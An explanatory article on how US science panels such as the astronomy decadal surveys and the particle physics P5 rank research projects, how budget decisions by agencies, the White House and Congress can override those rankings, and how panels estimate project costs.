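# How expert panels rank research priorities, and what happens when budgets override them

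## What a priority-setting panel is, and who controls the money

A priority-setting panel is a temporary committee of researchers that recommends which projects or questions a field should fund first. A funding agency usually asks for the advice and gives the panel written instructions (its charge), which set the questions, the deadline and the budget the panel should assume. The best-documented panels advise the US government. The National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science, run a decadal survey of astronomy roughly every ten years, and similar surveys for planetary science, Earth science and solar and space physics. The Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel, or P5, does the equivalent job for the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

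These panels rank telescopes, spacecraft and accelerators, some of which cost more than $1 billion each, but they have no money to give. The agencies and the White House decide what to request, then Congress appropriates the money, and all of them are free to disregard the ranking.

### How a ranking differs from other scientific advice

Peer review of grants, the most familiar kind of advice, works on a smaller scale than a priority-setting panel. Reviewers judge whether one team's proposal deserves the sum it asks for, while a panel ranks projects that no single grant competition would compare. A field can use both methods. In *Prioritizing Science*, his account of the astronomy survey he chaired for the 1990s, John Bahcall explains that his committee ranked large and moderate projects but left small ones unranked, because agencies could use peer review to respond quickly when something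 new turned up. Peer reviewers do not have the final say on funding either. An executive order of August 2025 allows agencies to use peer review on an advisory basis and gives political appointees the final decision on grants, according to *The Week of Aug. 29, 2025* (2025), a bulletin of the American Institute of Physics.

A scientific assessment, such as a report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, states what researchers know and how sure they are of it. A decadal survey includes such an assessment but also gives a government guidance on what to fund. According to *The Decadal Survey Process* (National Academies, 2015), the survey committee reviews the state of knowledge, picks the top questions for the coming decade, and then fits a programme of missions and facilities to those questions within a projected budget.

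An agency's strategic plan covers what to buy, but officials who answer to the President write it. NASA keeps its own planning separate from the surveys. According to *Exploring the NRO Opportunity for a Hubble-sized Wide-field Near-IR Space Telescope* (2012), a paper on what NASA might do with a telescope it had unexpectedly acquired, the agency treats the surveys as a roadmap of what scientists want, which it then combines with budgets and other practical concerns. The paper attributes the surveys' unusual weight to the fact that no other channel of advice to NASA involves the whole astronomical community.

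### Where the practice came from

The American practice began with a panel on ground-based astronomy, which the National Academy of Sciences set up late in 1962 under Albert Whitford, director of the Lick Observatory in California. The panel first met in January 1963 and published *Ground-Based Astronomy: A Ten-Year Program* in the autumn of 1964, according to the archive entry *Whitford Committee* at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO). The Academy wanted guiding principles and cost estimates for the use of federal funds. It also wanted the panel to examine possible imbalances in how federal support was divided between independent and university observatories, between optical and radio astronomy, and between work on the ground and work in space, as Physics Today reported in *Needs in Astronomy* (1963).

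Physics Today's *Ground‐based astronomy* (1965) introduced the astronomers' first survey as the first of several studies, with physics, chemistry and the use of computers in research to follow. Astronomers have now produced seven surveys, the latest in 2021, and since the 1972 report they have ranked space projects as well as ground-based ones (Pan and Trimble, 2023, *An Overview of Seven Astronomical Decadal Surveys*). Earth scientists completed their first survey in 2007.

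### Why some fields rank collectively

A large research facility is close to all-or-nothing, since half a telescope collects no data. It also spends years taking money that other projects could have used, and is then shared by people with quite different interests. For instance, astronomers apply for time on the Hubble Space Telescope for a huge range of projects, so reviewing any one team's proposal would miss most of the telescope's value. Researchers in a field that needs such facilities therefore have to choose a few of them together.

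Bahcall also gives a political reason for astronomers to set their own priorities. If they don't, he writes, funding agencies and congressional officials will do it for them, "and will do it less well". Optical and infrared astronomers had failed to agree among themselves during earlier surveys, which frustrated their attempts to get some of the major facilities they needed. A legislator who hears several teams each claim first place has little basis for choosing between them and a decent excuse to fund none of them. The National Academies therefore want a survey to represent a consensus that "special interests" cannot bypass by appealing to Congress or the administration.

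Researchers whose projects are left off the list still have to support it. Bahcall's committee studied about ten times as many initiatives as it endorsed. The National Academies' answer is to give everyone a fair hearing at the start, since nobody can promise equal results, and they concede that vocal minorities sometimes still object.

It is harder to establish how much all this helps. Most of the testimony comes from people who ran surveys, Bahcall included. Pan and Trimble counted what became of the requests in the first six astronomy surveys and found that roughly a third were operating within 15 years on mostly federal money. Another third came later or with mostly state, private or foreign money, and the rest never happened. Of the Whitford report's 13 requests, six were running within 15 years on mostly federal money and six never happened, both larger shares than for the six surveys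 overall. Pan and Trimble point out that they have no comparable United States without rankings to measure against. COBE, the first satellite to study the cosmic background radiation, was an important project that flew although no survey had ever quite ranked it.

### The yearly budget cycle

The federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September, and Congress decides most science spending one year at a time. Carrying out a ten-year ranking therefore takes ten rounds of budgeting, and the panel's advice doesn't bind anyone involved. The participants can disagree widely, as they did over NSF's budget for fiscal 2026, when the administration sought very deep cuts to science.

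**Agency planning.** Work on a budget starts about 18 months before the fiscal year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sends agencies guidance in the spring and typically expects their requests in September, 13 months before the fiscal year starts. Agency officials decide which ranked projects to request and how fast to build them, so the first departure from a panel's list can happen here, in private. Sometimes OMB's guidance leaves them little choice. For fiscal 2019, it told agencies to request no more than the previous year's budget had projected for them. P5 faces a further difficulty because it advises two agencies, and each prepares its own request.

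**The White House budget office.** OMB's examiners check each request against the President's policy aims, then reply with a "passback" that gives the agency's approved funding level and sometimes a change of policy. The agency can appeal, in some cases to the President. Because OMB has to fit the whole government into one budget, it can cut a telescope without judging its scientific merit. At OMB's suggestion, Bahcall's committee examined the technical heritage of the proposed projects. It also ranked ground and space projects in a single list, against the wishes of most agency staff, who worried that problems at another agency would delay the projects they favoured. Bahcall believed the single list made the report more credible, particularly at OMB.

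**The President's budget request.** The request is due by law on the first Monday in February, though Presidents often miss the deadline. It usually starts the congressional debate, but Congress doesn't have to adopt any of it. Agency officials must then defend the President's numbers in hearings, and OMB may review their testimony beforehand. This makes it hard for an agency that lost a ranked project in passback to tell Congress it wanted the project. The fiscal 2026 request for NSF was $3.9 billion, well under half the 2025 level, as Higher Ed Dive reported in *Senate advances bills rejecting Trump's efforts to slash research funding*.

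**The House and Senate marks.** Each chamber's appropriations committee has 12 subcommittees, each of which drafts a bill for its own set of agencies and proposes funding figures called marks. AIP's *Federal Science Budget Tracker* explains that committee reports accompany the bills and give more detail, program by program. A handful of legislators can therefore raise, cut or rescue a single project. One subcommittee covers both NASA and NSF, while another covers the Department of Energy, so a project that both of P5's agencies support needs money from two bills. The chambers disagreed with the President and with each other on NSF funding. The Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2025) gives a House mark of $7 billion and a Senate mark of $9 billion.

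House and Senate negotiators settle their differences over appropriations, often in private, and record the agreement in a joint explanatory statement. Both chambers then vote, and the President signs or vetoes the bill. The fiscal 2026 bill gave NSF about $8.8 billion, close to its 2025 level of $9.1 billion, as FedScoop reported in *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. It also gave NASA's science programmes $7.25 billion, although the President had asked for a 47% cut, according to Eos in *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026).

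An appropriation is a law that provides money, while an authorization only permits or recommends spending. An authorization can also set rules. The NASA Authorization Act of 2008, for example, requires decadal surveys to obtain independent cost evaluations. When P5 reported in 2023, its baseline budget scenario matched the targets of the CHIPS and Science Act and then grew by 3% a year (Peterson 2023, *US Particle Physics Leaders Agree on Priorities for Next Decade*). Because that act only authorized the spending, later Congresses still had to appropriate the money each year and could choose not to.

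Congress often misses the 1 October deadline and passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that holds agencies at existing funding levels. On 30 November 2026, neither chamber had finished the 12 bills for fiscal 2027, and the current stopgap had 11 days left, according to Trapnell (2026) in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. Flat funding is awkward for a project whose construction costs should be rising. Congress can make exceptions, and OMB had just asked for several, including $2 billion more for Artemis, NASA's Moon programme, according to the law firm Akin in *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). If a ranked telescope is missing from such a list, its funding stays at last year's level unless a sponsor in Congress secures an exception.

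**The agency's spending plan.** Congress typically appropriates a lump sum for each account, and the agency divides it up. OMB releases the money in portions, often by quarter or by project. Officials can generally move money between programs within an account ("reprogramming") unless a statute forbids it or requires notice to Congress, but they need specific legal authority to move money between accounts. An agency can therefore slow one ranked project and give more money to another without a new vote in Congress.

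The President can also try to cancel money that Congress has already provided. Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress's Purse Strings But December Is Coming* explains that under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, he may propose a cancellation and withhold the funds for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers it. If he does this in the last days of the fiscal year, the money expires before the 45 days are up. The administration did so in September 2026 with $810 million, though Akin's list of affected departments does not include Energy, NASA or NSF. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the act does not allow this, and OMB disputes that conclusion. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), another law firm's newsletter, reports that the Supreme Court let a larger cancellation of this kind go ahead in 2025 without ruling on whether it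 was lawful.

Money can also go out slowly. By mid-April 2026, NSF had awarded 613 grants in the fiscal year, about 20% of the number at the same point in each of fiscal years 2021 to 2024, as APS News reported in *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts to science* (2026). Some of that lag may reflect the long autumn shutdown and an appropriation that arrived months late, so the count alone cannot show intent. Still, a near-normal appropriation had not yet produced a near-normal year of research. Riddle (2026), in *President Trump aimed to cut science funding*, similarly warns that restored funds did not guarantee the return of NASA programs that the administration had cut.

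### What counts as an override

An override is a decision to drop, delay or reorder a ranked item for a reason other than a change in its scientific merit. The project may cost more than estimated, the budget may be smaller than the panel assumed, or a President or Congress may want something else. The term implies no misconduct. Bahcall's survey ranked the Large Earth-based Solar Telescope near the bottom of its moderate-sized projects, and tight budgets ended the project. This was a mild override because the cut was consistent with the panel's own ranking.

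Ranked projects sometimes disappear because the science is outdated, not because a budget overrode the ranking. Pan and Trimble say of the third of projects that never happened that "we might well not want them now". EXIST, a proposed X-ray survey mission, was on the 2001 list but not the 2010 list, and went no further. When a later panel leaves a project out, that is decent but not conclusive evidence that researchers themselves had moved on. Ten years without money can make a good project obsolete, so an override in one decade may look like outdated science in the next.

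In other cases the panel itself provides a decision rule, an instruction in its report on what to cut, delay or add if costs or budgets change. P5's 2023 report contains guidance that works this way. For a budget that grows by only 2% a year, Peterson reports, the panel's advice is still to build CMB-S4, an array of telescopes for studying the cosmic background radiation, at full scope, and to limit the upgrades to DUNE, a large neutrino experiment. An agency that trimmed DUNE's upgrades under such a budget would be following the panel's advice, but one that gave up CMB-S4 to keep all the upgrades would be overriding it, even if the shortage were real.

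## How proposals become a ranked list

The 2023 P5 took 13 months to reduce the field's proposals to a ranked list of five new projects. Hitoshi Murayama of the University of California, Berkeley, chaired the panel, which had about 30 members, five of them from institutions outside the United States. The panel collected ideas in public and chose among them in private, as astronomers do in their decadal surveys.

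### From the charge to the town halls

According to P5's *Exploring the Quantum Universe* (2023), the Department of Energy (DOE) and NSF issued the charge on 2 November 2022 to the High Energy Physics Advisory Panel (HEPAP), the standing committee that sets up each P5 and votes on its report. The agencies wanted a programme for fiscal 2024 to 2033 that would fit two budget scenarios and a 20-year strategy.

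The agencies' instructions narrowed the panel's choices before it met. Several projects from the 2014 list were still under construction, and the agencies said they took their commitments to finish them "very seriously". They excluded routine upkeep of DOE's infrastructure from the panel's remit. They didn't expect the panel to consider small projects one by one, but they asked for a balance of large, medium and small projects that would produce results throughout the decade.

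Many of the proposals came from Snowmass, a community study that the American Physical Society's Division of Particles and Fields organised. Physicists wrote separate reports on colliders, neutrinos, rare processes, the cosmos, theory, accelerators, instruments, computing and underground laboratories, and early-career physicists wrote their own. Together, the proposed projects would have cost many times what P5's budget scenarios allowed.

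The panel then held six town halls. Berkeley drew 513 registrations in February 2023, Fermilab and Argonne 797 in March, Brookhaven 666 in April and SLAC 512 in May. Two online meetings in June drew 159, all early-career physicists, and 119. These figures count registrations and some people probably signed up more than once, so the total of about 2,800 overstates how many physicists took part. Getting to speak was harder. Murayama and Heeger (2023), in *Report from the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5)*, put demand for the short-remark slots at three times the supply. (Karsten Heeger of Yale was the deputy chair.)

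### Closed meetings and a one-week review

The panel deliberated in four closed meetings, totalling 14 days, between 31 May and 4 August 2023. Working groups also heard from agency officials, the leaders of the previous P5 and others. The early-career town hall took place three days after the first closed meeting ended and before the other three.

Under the rules Murayama and Heeger describe, the panel could discuss anything, including projects already under construction. Members recorded their conflicts of interest and declared them when a relevant project came up. They could then state facts about that project but not give opinions. The panel never voted. The chairs reasoned that if 30 members couldn't agree, the panel could hardly expect support from thousands of physicists.

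A list ranked by consensus is harder to use later because it doesn't record how close the decisions were. An agency official can see that the CMB-S4 telescopes ranked ahead of the next phase of the DUNE neutrino experiment, but not whether the panel thought it was a close call.

The panel gave the agencies preliminary recommendations in September. On 25 October it sent the draft report to 15 peer reviewers, with a deadline of 31 October. P5 says their comments made the report much clearer but did not change the recommendations themselves. The reviewers had little chance of changing the ranking, because they had only a week to read the draft and the agencies already had the preliminary recommendations. HEPAP approved the report at its meeting on 7 and 8 December 2023, subject to small corrections.

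### The criteria

The panel sorted projects by the US contribution to their construction cost and set minimum requirements for each size.

| Size | Scientific potential | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Large (over $250M) | Paradigm-changing discovery potential | World-leading and unique |
| Medium ($50M–$250M) | Excellent discovery potential, or development of major tools | World-class and competitive |
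| Small (under $50M) | Discovery potential, well-defined measurements or outstanding technology development | World-class, and an excellent training ground |

The panel judged large and medium projects first on scientific merit, then on design maturity and technical risk. With help from a subcommittee on costs, it then considered what each project would cost to build, run and use for research over 10 to 20 years. The total cost of the chosen projects had to be within a few percent of the budget scenarios.

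The panel also checked the balance of the programme. It wanted small projects alongside large ones, because small ones finish sooner and give young scientists a chance to lead. It weighed facilities in the United States, which help the country keep its leading position, against shares in projects abroad, which cost less. It had to leave enough money for research as well as construction, since research funding pays the students and postdocs who analyse the data. It also wanted to keep investing in accelerators and detectors for later decades.

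P5 says it made some of its choices partly to free up money for theory, computing, instruments, accelerator research and small experiments, so a project could do well on its own merits and still lose out.

### What made the list

The panel's highest priority, whatever the budget, was to finish and run what the field had already started. This included an upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as well as the first phase of DUNE and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory. It then ranked five new projects:

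1. CMB-S4, with telescopes at both the South Pole and in Chile.
2. A second phase of DUNE, with a stronger neutrino beam from Fermilab, a third distant detector and a better detector close to the source.
3. A US share in a Higgs factory abroad, a collider that would produce Higgs bosons in large numbers so that physicists could measure them precisely.
4. A third-generation dark matter detector, preferably in the United States, so sensitive that neutrinos would become background noise.
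5. IceCube-Gen2, an expanded neutrino observatory at the South Pole.

This is the only ranked list in the report. The panel numbered its six recommendations by theme and left the other lists unordered. The five projects are not wholly comparable, because the panel had no information on budget limits for IceCube-Gen2, which it ranked fifth. When NSF alone was expected to provide the US money for a project, the agencies asked the panel only whether the science was relevant to particle physics. The ranking therefore doesn't show how IceCube-Gen2 compares with the other four as a use of the same budget.

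### What the panel refused

P5 also published its reasons for turning down nine proposals, at least under the baseline budget, which makes it easier to see what decided the ranking.

Money was the main obstacle for four of them. A Higgs factory in the US would have cost more than $3 billion, and the panel couldn't fit it into the next 20 years without a budget several times larger. Since physicists in Europe and Japan were already working on designs, the panel recommended joining one of their projects. It also rejected a replacement for Fermilab's booster accelerator, preferring a cheaper upgrade that would deliver slightly less beam power (2.1 megawatts instead of 2.4) but sooner. It liked both proposals for third-generation dark matter detectors but could afford only one. A fourth distant detector for DUNE got only research money, partly because DUNE could reach its goals with three.

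Other proposals weren't ready. Spec-S5, a successor to the current DESI survey of galaxies, would have helped physicists study dark energy, dark matter and the early universe. The panel endorsed those aims but found the proposal and its cost estimate too immature, so it recommended research on the technology instead. The panel also wanted to see how the Mu2e experiment performed before paying for a more sensitive version. Two proposals for new detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, MATHUSLA and the Forward Physics Facility, depended on civil engineering that CERN had not yet decided on.

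The panel questioned the scientific case for only one of the nine proposals, srEDM, which would have looked for a slight separation of electric charge inside particles. Even then, it weighed the science against the cost. In most cases, then, the panel thought the science was good. It chose between proposals mainly by price, readiness and how well they fitted with everything else.

### How astronomers do it

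Astronomers use a larger process with more layers. Their latest survey began with a call for white papers, short documents in which researchers describe a scientific opportunity and what pursuing it would require. Researchers submitted 573, according to the American Astronomical Society's *The Current State of Astronomy Research, Summarized in 573 Papers*. A further call covered projects and the state of the profession. In all, about 150 experts reviewed nearly 900 papers over more than two years, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023).

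The experts sat on 13 panels. SpaceNews reported that six dealt with scientific subjects, six with the missions and facilities needed, and one with the profession. A steering committee sat above the panels, and the American Astronomical Society (2019) expected it to have 18 members and to be responsible for the final recommendations. Anyone could submit a nomination. The committee and panels said little in public once they started work, and *Space.com* described the process as highly confidential in *New Decade, New Cosmic Priorities*.

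The panels do most of the sorting, but their rankings don't bind the committee. The division of labour varies between surveys. For the 2010 astronomy survey, the National Academies first had five panels choose scientific questions, then disbanded those panels. Four other panels looked for missions and facilities that could answer the questions. The organisers wanted to stop people from choosing questions to suit a telescope they already had in mind, according to the National Academies' *The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (2015). The science panels produced 20 questions and six areas ripe for discovery, and did not try to rank them across the field. The extra stage strained the two-year schedule.

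Planetary scientists took the opposite approach in their 2011 survey, where the same panels handled both questions and missions. They sent promising ideas to design centres, assigned a panel member to each design team as the "science champion", and used the results to rank the missions. This approach probably gives a panel a better idea of what it is ranking, but it brings back the risk that a favourite mission will shape the questions.

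### Ranking on merit or within a budget

Bahcall is the clearest advocate of ranking on science alone. "Stick to the science" was the one recommendation he would have made to later surveys. He argued that astronomers can judge astronomy but have no special skill in guessing what Congress will want. Early in the 1991 survey, some people from a federal agency tried to coach the committee in political strategy. They stopped when members explained that the committee was judging only scientific merit.

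About 300 people served on the survey's 15 panels, and each member of the main committee was also vice-chair of a panel. The committee held three straw ballots to identify the serious contenders, then heard each panel chair argue for that panel's favourites. On the night before the final decision, Bahcall wrote out a draft ranking by hand. The next day the members went round the table suggesting changes and adopted the result unanimously. Bahcall had expected hard bargaining and credits the rule about politics for its absence. He also mentions that without agreement in Irvine, California, the members would have had to meet again in Washington in August.

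The committee sorted projects into large, moderate and small by cost, but within each group a low price did not affect a project's rank. Its top moderate project, by far the cheapest on that list, was adaptive optics, which corrects the blur that the atmosphere adds to images. The retired diplomat George Kennan noticed this at one of Bahcall's talks and said he could not remember another case of a government's advisers putting the cheapest item first.

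Bahcall kept politics out of the ranking, but politics did affect the survey in other ways. Before the committee formed, he asked officials in Washington what the report should cover, and it included a chapter on lunar astronomy because NASA's administrator asked for one.

P5 worked under different rules. The agencies gave it budget figures and asked for a programme that could fit them, so the panel considered cost when deciding which projects to recommend and in what form. Its members also agreed that the programme should support US leadership and use facilities that only the United States has. Whether a dark matter detector was in South Dakota or Italy could therefore matter, though it wouldn't in a strict merit ranking.

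The National Academies agree with P5 that no group can rank a whole discipline on science alone. At a 2012 workshop, the heads of NASA's science divisions or their representatives suggested that surveys rank only the science and leave the choice of missions to the agency. Most participants disagreed, and the Academies later did too. Their example is whether missions to Mars matter more than visits to Jupiter's icy moons. A committee can only really answer that by considering which missions are feasible and how much each would achieve.

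This objection to Bahcall is weaker than it sounds, because his committee ranked telescopes and spacecraft, not abstract questions. The committee also seems to have considered readiness, since the 1991 list omits the Auger cosmic-ray observatory, which he was personally excited about, and he notes that the proposal wasn't yet mature. The real disagreement is over money. A merit ranking gives an agency an order of preference but doesn't show which combination of projects it can afford. P5's ranking comes with an affordable programme, but that programme depends on the budget figures being roughly right.

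Later surveys have mostly moved towards P5's approach. The astronomers' 2010 criteria included technical readiness and value to the nation, and the planetary scientists considered science return per dollar. Particle physicists have tried both approaches. While P5 was working, a separate National Academies panel used the same input from physicists to take a longer view of the field, without financial limits.

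### Do panels favour incumbents and large projects?

The people best placed to judge a $500 million experiment have often spent their careers on similar ones, so they may sincerely overrate the next version of their own work. Recruitment can make this worse. The American Astronomical Society's *Remembering Past Decadal Surveys Before the Astro2020 Report Releases* (2021) advises astronomers that Academies staff are more likely to think of them when recruiting if they are prominent and co-write white papers. Bahcall filled most of a notebook with astronomers' opinions of their colleagues and picked the people everyone respected. His 15-member committee included two directors of national observatories.

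Before HEPAP voted on the P5 report, DOE's lawyers reviewed the members' financial disclosures. On their advice, HEPAP excluded four members from the vote because they worked at Fermilab or SLAC, laboratories with a large stake in the outcome. A member employed by Oak Ridge, another national laboratory, could vote but could not take part in discussions specific to her employer. The conflict-of-interest record gives no reason for the difference, though Oak Ridge does much less particle physics.

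These exclusions applied only to the last step, approving the finished report. Five employees of Fermilab, SLAC, Brookhaven and Lawrence Berkeley sat on P5 for the whole process, and a sixth member joined Fermilab in September 2023. They helped write the ranking under the rule that let them offer facts but not opinions. Eleven of the 12 people on the cost subcommittee also worked at national laboratories. Three other P5 members, including HEPAP's interim chair, also served on HEPAP, and none of them was among the four excluded from voting on the report.

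One of the 15 peer reviewers, John Carlstrom of the University of Chicago, was a leader of CMB-S4, the top-ranked new project. His involvement probably made no difference to the ranking, since the review changed no recommendation, but it meant that the case for CMB-S4 was not tested only by outsiders. Another reviewer, Sekhar Chivukula, was on the committee that then voted on the report.

The outcome gives mixed evidence of bias. The panel deliberately put existing projects first, as the agencies had strongly hinted it should. Two of the five new projects, IceCube-Gen2 and the second phase of DUNE, expand existing experiments, and each of the five would cost the United States at least $100 million. But the panel also turned down four successors or additions to existing facilities: Fermilab's booster replacement, DUNE's fourth distant detector, Spec-S5 and the follow-up to Mu2e. A panel that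 only protected incumbents would have accepted more of these. Building on an existing facility can also be the cheapest way to do good science, so some of the incumbents' success may be deserved.

Defenders of panels can point to their broad membership. Most members of P5 came from universities or from abroad, so members from a host laboratory could not have pushed its project through even if the panel had voted. P5 worked by consensus instead, which prevents a few determined members from imposing a favourite project but may let them block its removal.

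Outside review looks like a weaker safeguard. The review of the 1991 astronomy survey was more demanding, with 18 anonymous referees, some from other disciplines, and Bahcall had to answer every comment in writing. Those referees didn't suggest changing the priorities either. Perhaps both rankings were sound, but referees who see only the finished argument are better at finding gaps in it than at judging what the panel left out.

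Reserving money for small projects helps them more, because they then compete with one another and not with DUNE. P5 recommended a new DOE fund for small experiments, called Advancing Science and Technology through Agile Experiments (ASTAE), with regular open competitions. The panel suggested that MATHUSLA and parts of the Forward Physics Facility, which it had turned down as major projects, could apply to the fund as smaller ones. Solar and space physicists went further in their 2013 survey. They did not automatically carry over missions from the previous survey, and once the programme already under way was complete, their top recommendations were modest research investments and more frequent small missions.

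But such funds are easy to cut. In the lower of P5's two budget scenarios, ASTAE would receive much less money, while CMB-S4 and IceCube-Gen2 would keep their full scope.

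## How panels estimate costs and plan for uncertain budgets

A panel that fits its programme to a budget must forecast what each project will cost and how much money the agencies will have. Both forecasts in the astronomers' 2001 survey were wrong. The survey recommended nine space missions for NASA to tackle by 2010. By September 2008, NASA had launched only one of them, the Fermi gamma-ray telescope, and planned to launch another the following January, SpaceNews reported.

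Jon Morse, who ran NASA's astrophysics division, blamed unrealistic cost estimates and overly optimistic budget projections, which had given the agency far more projects than it could carry out. John Huchra, president of the American Astronomical Society, put more weight on the budget. At the time of the survey, the economy was strong, NASA's astrophysics budget was rising and there was serious talk of doubling NSF's. He thought astronomers would have got much of what they asked for if those trends had continued, even with the low cost estimates. Neither man was a neutral judge, and a count of launches can't show how much each mistake contributed. Morse also objected to the count because it ignored what NASA had spent on Hubble and on university research.

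### Why surveys stopped relying on advocates' figures

Earlier surveys had no process for checking the costs that a mission's advocates supplied, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *CATE Overview* (2016). The Earth scientists tried to do better in their 2007 survey, but they had no money for outside help. The chairs asked several members to work out a "sense of the cost" of each mission, and by May 2006 the survey had costed about 30 concepts. Randall Friedl of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory later described the results at a workshop, which the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned in Decadal Planning in Space Science* (2013) summarises. (The National Research Council was the name under which the National Academies then issued such reports.)

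Friedl said the estimates were good to one significant figure at best. That was enough to tell a $300 million mission from a $900 million one, and to show that NASA's baseline budget couldn't pay for even the smallest credible programme. The missions' proponents then negotiated and merged the 30 concepts into 17 missions, which were too complex for such a crude method. According to the summary, the lack of realistic costs for key missions "caused a lot of trouble".

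The National Academies first used independent estimates in 2007, when the contractor SAIC priced five missions for a review of NASA's Beyond Einstein programme. Congress saw the benefit, according to the Academies, and added its requirement for independent evaluations the following year. The requirement covers technical readiness as well as lifetime cost, and applies "wherever possible". The committee for the 2010 astronomy survey was also instructed not to accept estimates uncritically from proponents or agencies. NASA paid for 19 studies of possible missions to give the estimators something to work on.

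### How CATE works

The 2010 survey introduced a method called cost and technical evaluation, or CATE, and hired the Aerospace Corporation to carry it out. The survey's panels chose the candidates on scientific grounds. The evaluation was meant for projects that would cost more than about $350 million at NASA, or $75 million at NSF or the Department of Energy. Project teams answered two rounds of requests for information, then follow-up questions from the contractor. For a space mission, the work goes roughly as follows:

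1. Engineers compare the concept with spacecraft that already exist, identify technology that isn't ready, and rate the technical risk as low, medium or high.
2. Estimators price each part of the mission using several cost models and past projects, so that no single model can bias the result. They then combine the parts statistically.
3. They add money for "threats", which are the ways missions tend to grow. A spacecraft that gains weight may need a larger rocket, for example.
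4. They draw an S-curve, a graph of the probability that the mission will finish at or below each possible total cost. The survey uses the figure with a 70% probability.

A CATE figure is often higher than a conventional independent estimate because it includes an allowance for threats. The National Academies cite 20 space missions from 2008 to 2010. Between early design and launch, their mass grew by 37%, power needs by 41%, schedules by 38% and costs by 56%. The contractor used such data to predict how much a new concept would grow.

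The National Research Council's 2010 survey, *New Worlds, New Horizons in Astronomy and Astrophysics*, compares CATE's cost estimates with the projects' own for three missions: JDEM-Omega, which would study dark energy; LISA, which would detect gravitational waves; and IXO, an X-ray observatory. CATE's estimates averaged 55% higher. On the contractor's S-curves, the missions had only a 10% to 15% chance of being finished for the price their teams gave. Across the space projects, reserves and threats accounted for about 37% of the total cost, more than the instruments and spacecraft combined.

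The committee considered these estimates realistic because they were in line with the costs of about 40 earlier missions of similar complexity. That is reassuring, but the Aerospace Corporation also built the tool for this comparison. The comparison used only successful missions, so it would exclude any project that NASA cancelled because its costs ran out of control.

Even a perfectly calibrated cost estimate with a 70% chance of being sufficient has a 30% chance of being exceeded. If a panel recommends five projects with such estimates and their costs are independent, the chance that all five stay within their estimates is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Savings on one project may cover an overrun on another, but the panel should still expect at least one project to cost more than planned.

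CATE can change what a panel recommends. In their 2011 survey, planetary scientists gave the science of the Jupiter Europa Orbiter a very high priority but judged the proposed mission unaffordable. Some teams in the 2010 astronomy survey complained that they had too little chance to correct misunderstandings about their projects. Jay Bookbinder, who led the IXO proposal, said his team could easily have offered a simpler and cheaper mission if it had known what science the survey committee would want. He suggested a quick "sniff test" of each concept's cost, so that teams could trim their designs before the full evaluation. He had an obvious interest in such a change, but a midterm review, the National Academies' *New Worlds, New Horizons* (2016), also advised future surveys to explore ways to give teams feedback. Giving feedback is difficult because the committee's deliberations are confidential,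 partly to protect its independence.

CATE was less suited to ground-based telescopes. The contractor had almost no database of large past projects, so it had to extrapolate from existing facilities. It also had no independent way to check what a telescope would cost to run, a serious gap because NSF's astronomy division pays operating costs from the same budget as research grants and smaller projects. Still, CATE roughly predicted the cost growth of two proposed giant telescopes, the Thirty Meter Telescope and the Giant Magellan Telescope.

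### What changed with TRACE

For the 2020 survey, the Aerospace Corporation used a revised method called Technical, Risk, and Cost Evaluation, or TRACE. Teams with mature designs answered a more detailed request for information than teams with less mature ones. NASA had already paid for teams to develop its large mission concepts and had run its own independent assessment of them. The survey's panels could therefore compare the team's, NASA's and the Aerospace Corporation's figures for a large space mission.

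The contractor assessed threats with Monte Carlo simulations, which simulate each project many times with different combinations of problems and record the cost each time. It then added reserves until every project had a 70% probability of meeting both its budget and its schedule. The common standard let the panels compare detailed designs with rough ones. The panels also received S-curves for cost and schedule, ratings of technical risk, and the spare mass and power in each design.

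The National Academies stress that these figures were broad guidance and "not definitive cost or schedule estimates". For ground projects, TRACE left out operating costs and funding threats, such as money arriving late, so the survey's panels had to consider both with help from unpaid consultants. The contractor's 70% chance of success for a ground-based telescope therefore assumed that Congress and the agency would provide the money on time.

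### P5's lighter method

P5's cost subcommittee examined projects costing more than $250 million. Its instructions stated that it would "not prepare its own estimates". Each project named a contact person, who received 20 questions and had a week to answer them. The subcommittee's 12 members formed eight teams of three, one for each project, so each member worked on two projects. The chairs considered possible conflicts of interest when assigning members to teams.

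Each team started from the proponents' answers and used its own experience to produce three versions of the project's funding and schedule:

- **Low:** possible but optimistic, since most things would have to go right.
- **Middle:** moderately probable.
- **High:** pessimistic but not unlikely.

The subcommittee began work in March 2023 and reported on 30 June, after two of P5's four closed meetings. The review was quick and covered some things that TRACE left out for ground projects, including operating costs and the risk that foreign partners wouldn't deliver their share. But the three estimates had no probabilities attached, so nobody can tell whether "moderately probable" costs for different projects were equally safe. The method also relied heavily on what proponents chose to disclose in a week. Experienced project managers can spot an implausible schedule, but they may miss problems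 that a fresh estimate would reveal. Medium-sized projects got no such review, although many would have exceeded CATE's $75 million threshold.

### P5's two budget scenarios

The charge asked P5 for a programme under each of two budgets for the Department of Energy's particle physics:

1. The lower scenario took the President's budget request for fiscal 2023 as its starting point and grew by 2% a year from 2024 to 2033.
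2. The higher scenario was P5's baseline: the CHIPS and Science Act's targets for 2023 to 2027, then growth of 3% a year.

Neither scenario started from money that Congress had appropriated. One began with a request, and the other with an authorization.

P5 assumed that prices would rise by 3% a year. The baseline budget would therefore gain purchasing power for a few years and then stay level. In the lower scenario, the budget would grow by 2% a year in dollars but buy less each year. After ten years, it would buy about 9% less than at the start ((1.02 ÷ 1.03)^10 ≈ 0.907). Over the decade, the losses would add up to roughly half of one year's budget. P5 warned that inflation might exceed 3%. At 4%, the loss after ten years would be about 18%.

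The panel could not spread this loss evenly because it wanted to finish projects already under construction and keep research funding at its current level or higher. New projects therefore had to absorb much of the loss. The United States would join a Higgs factory later and contribute less. It would pay for less than half of a third-generation dark matter detector, which would have to be built abroad, and would give up its leadership in that area. Funding for small experiments, theory and technology research would still rise, but by less.

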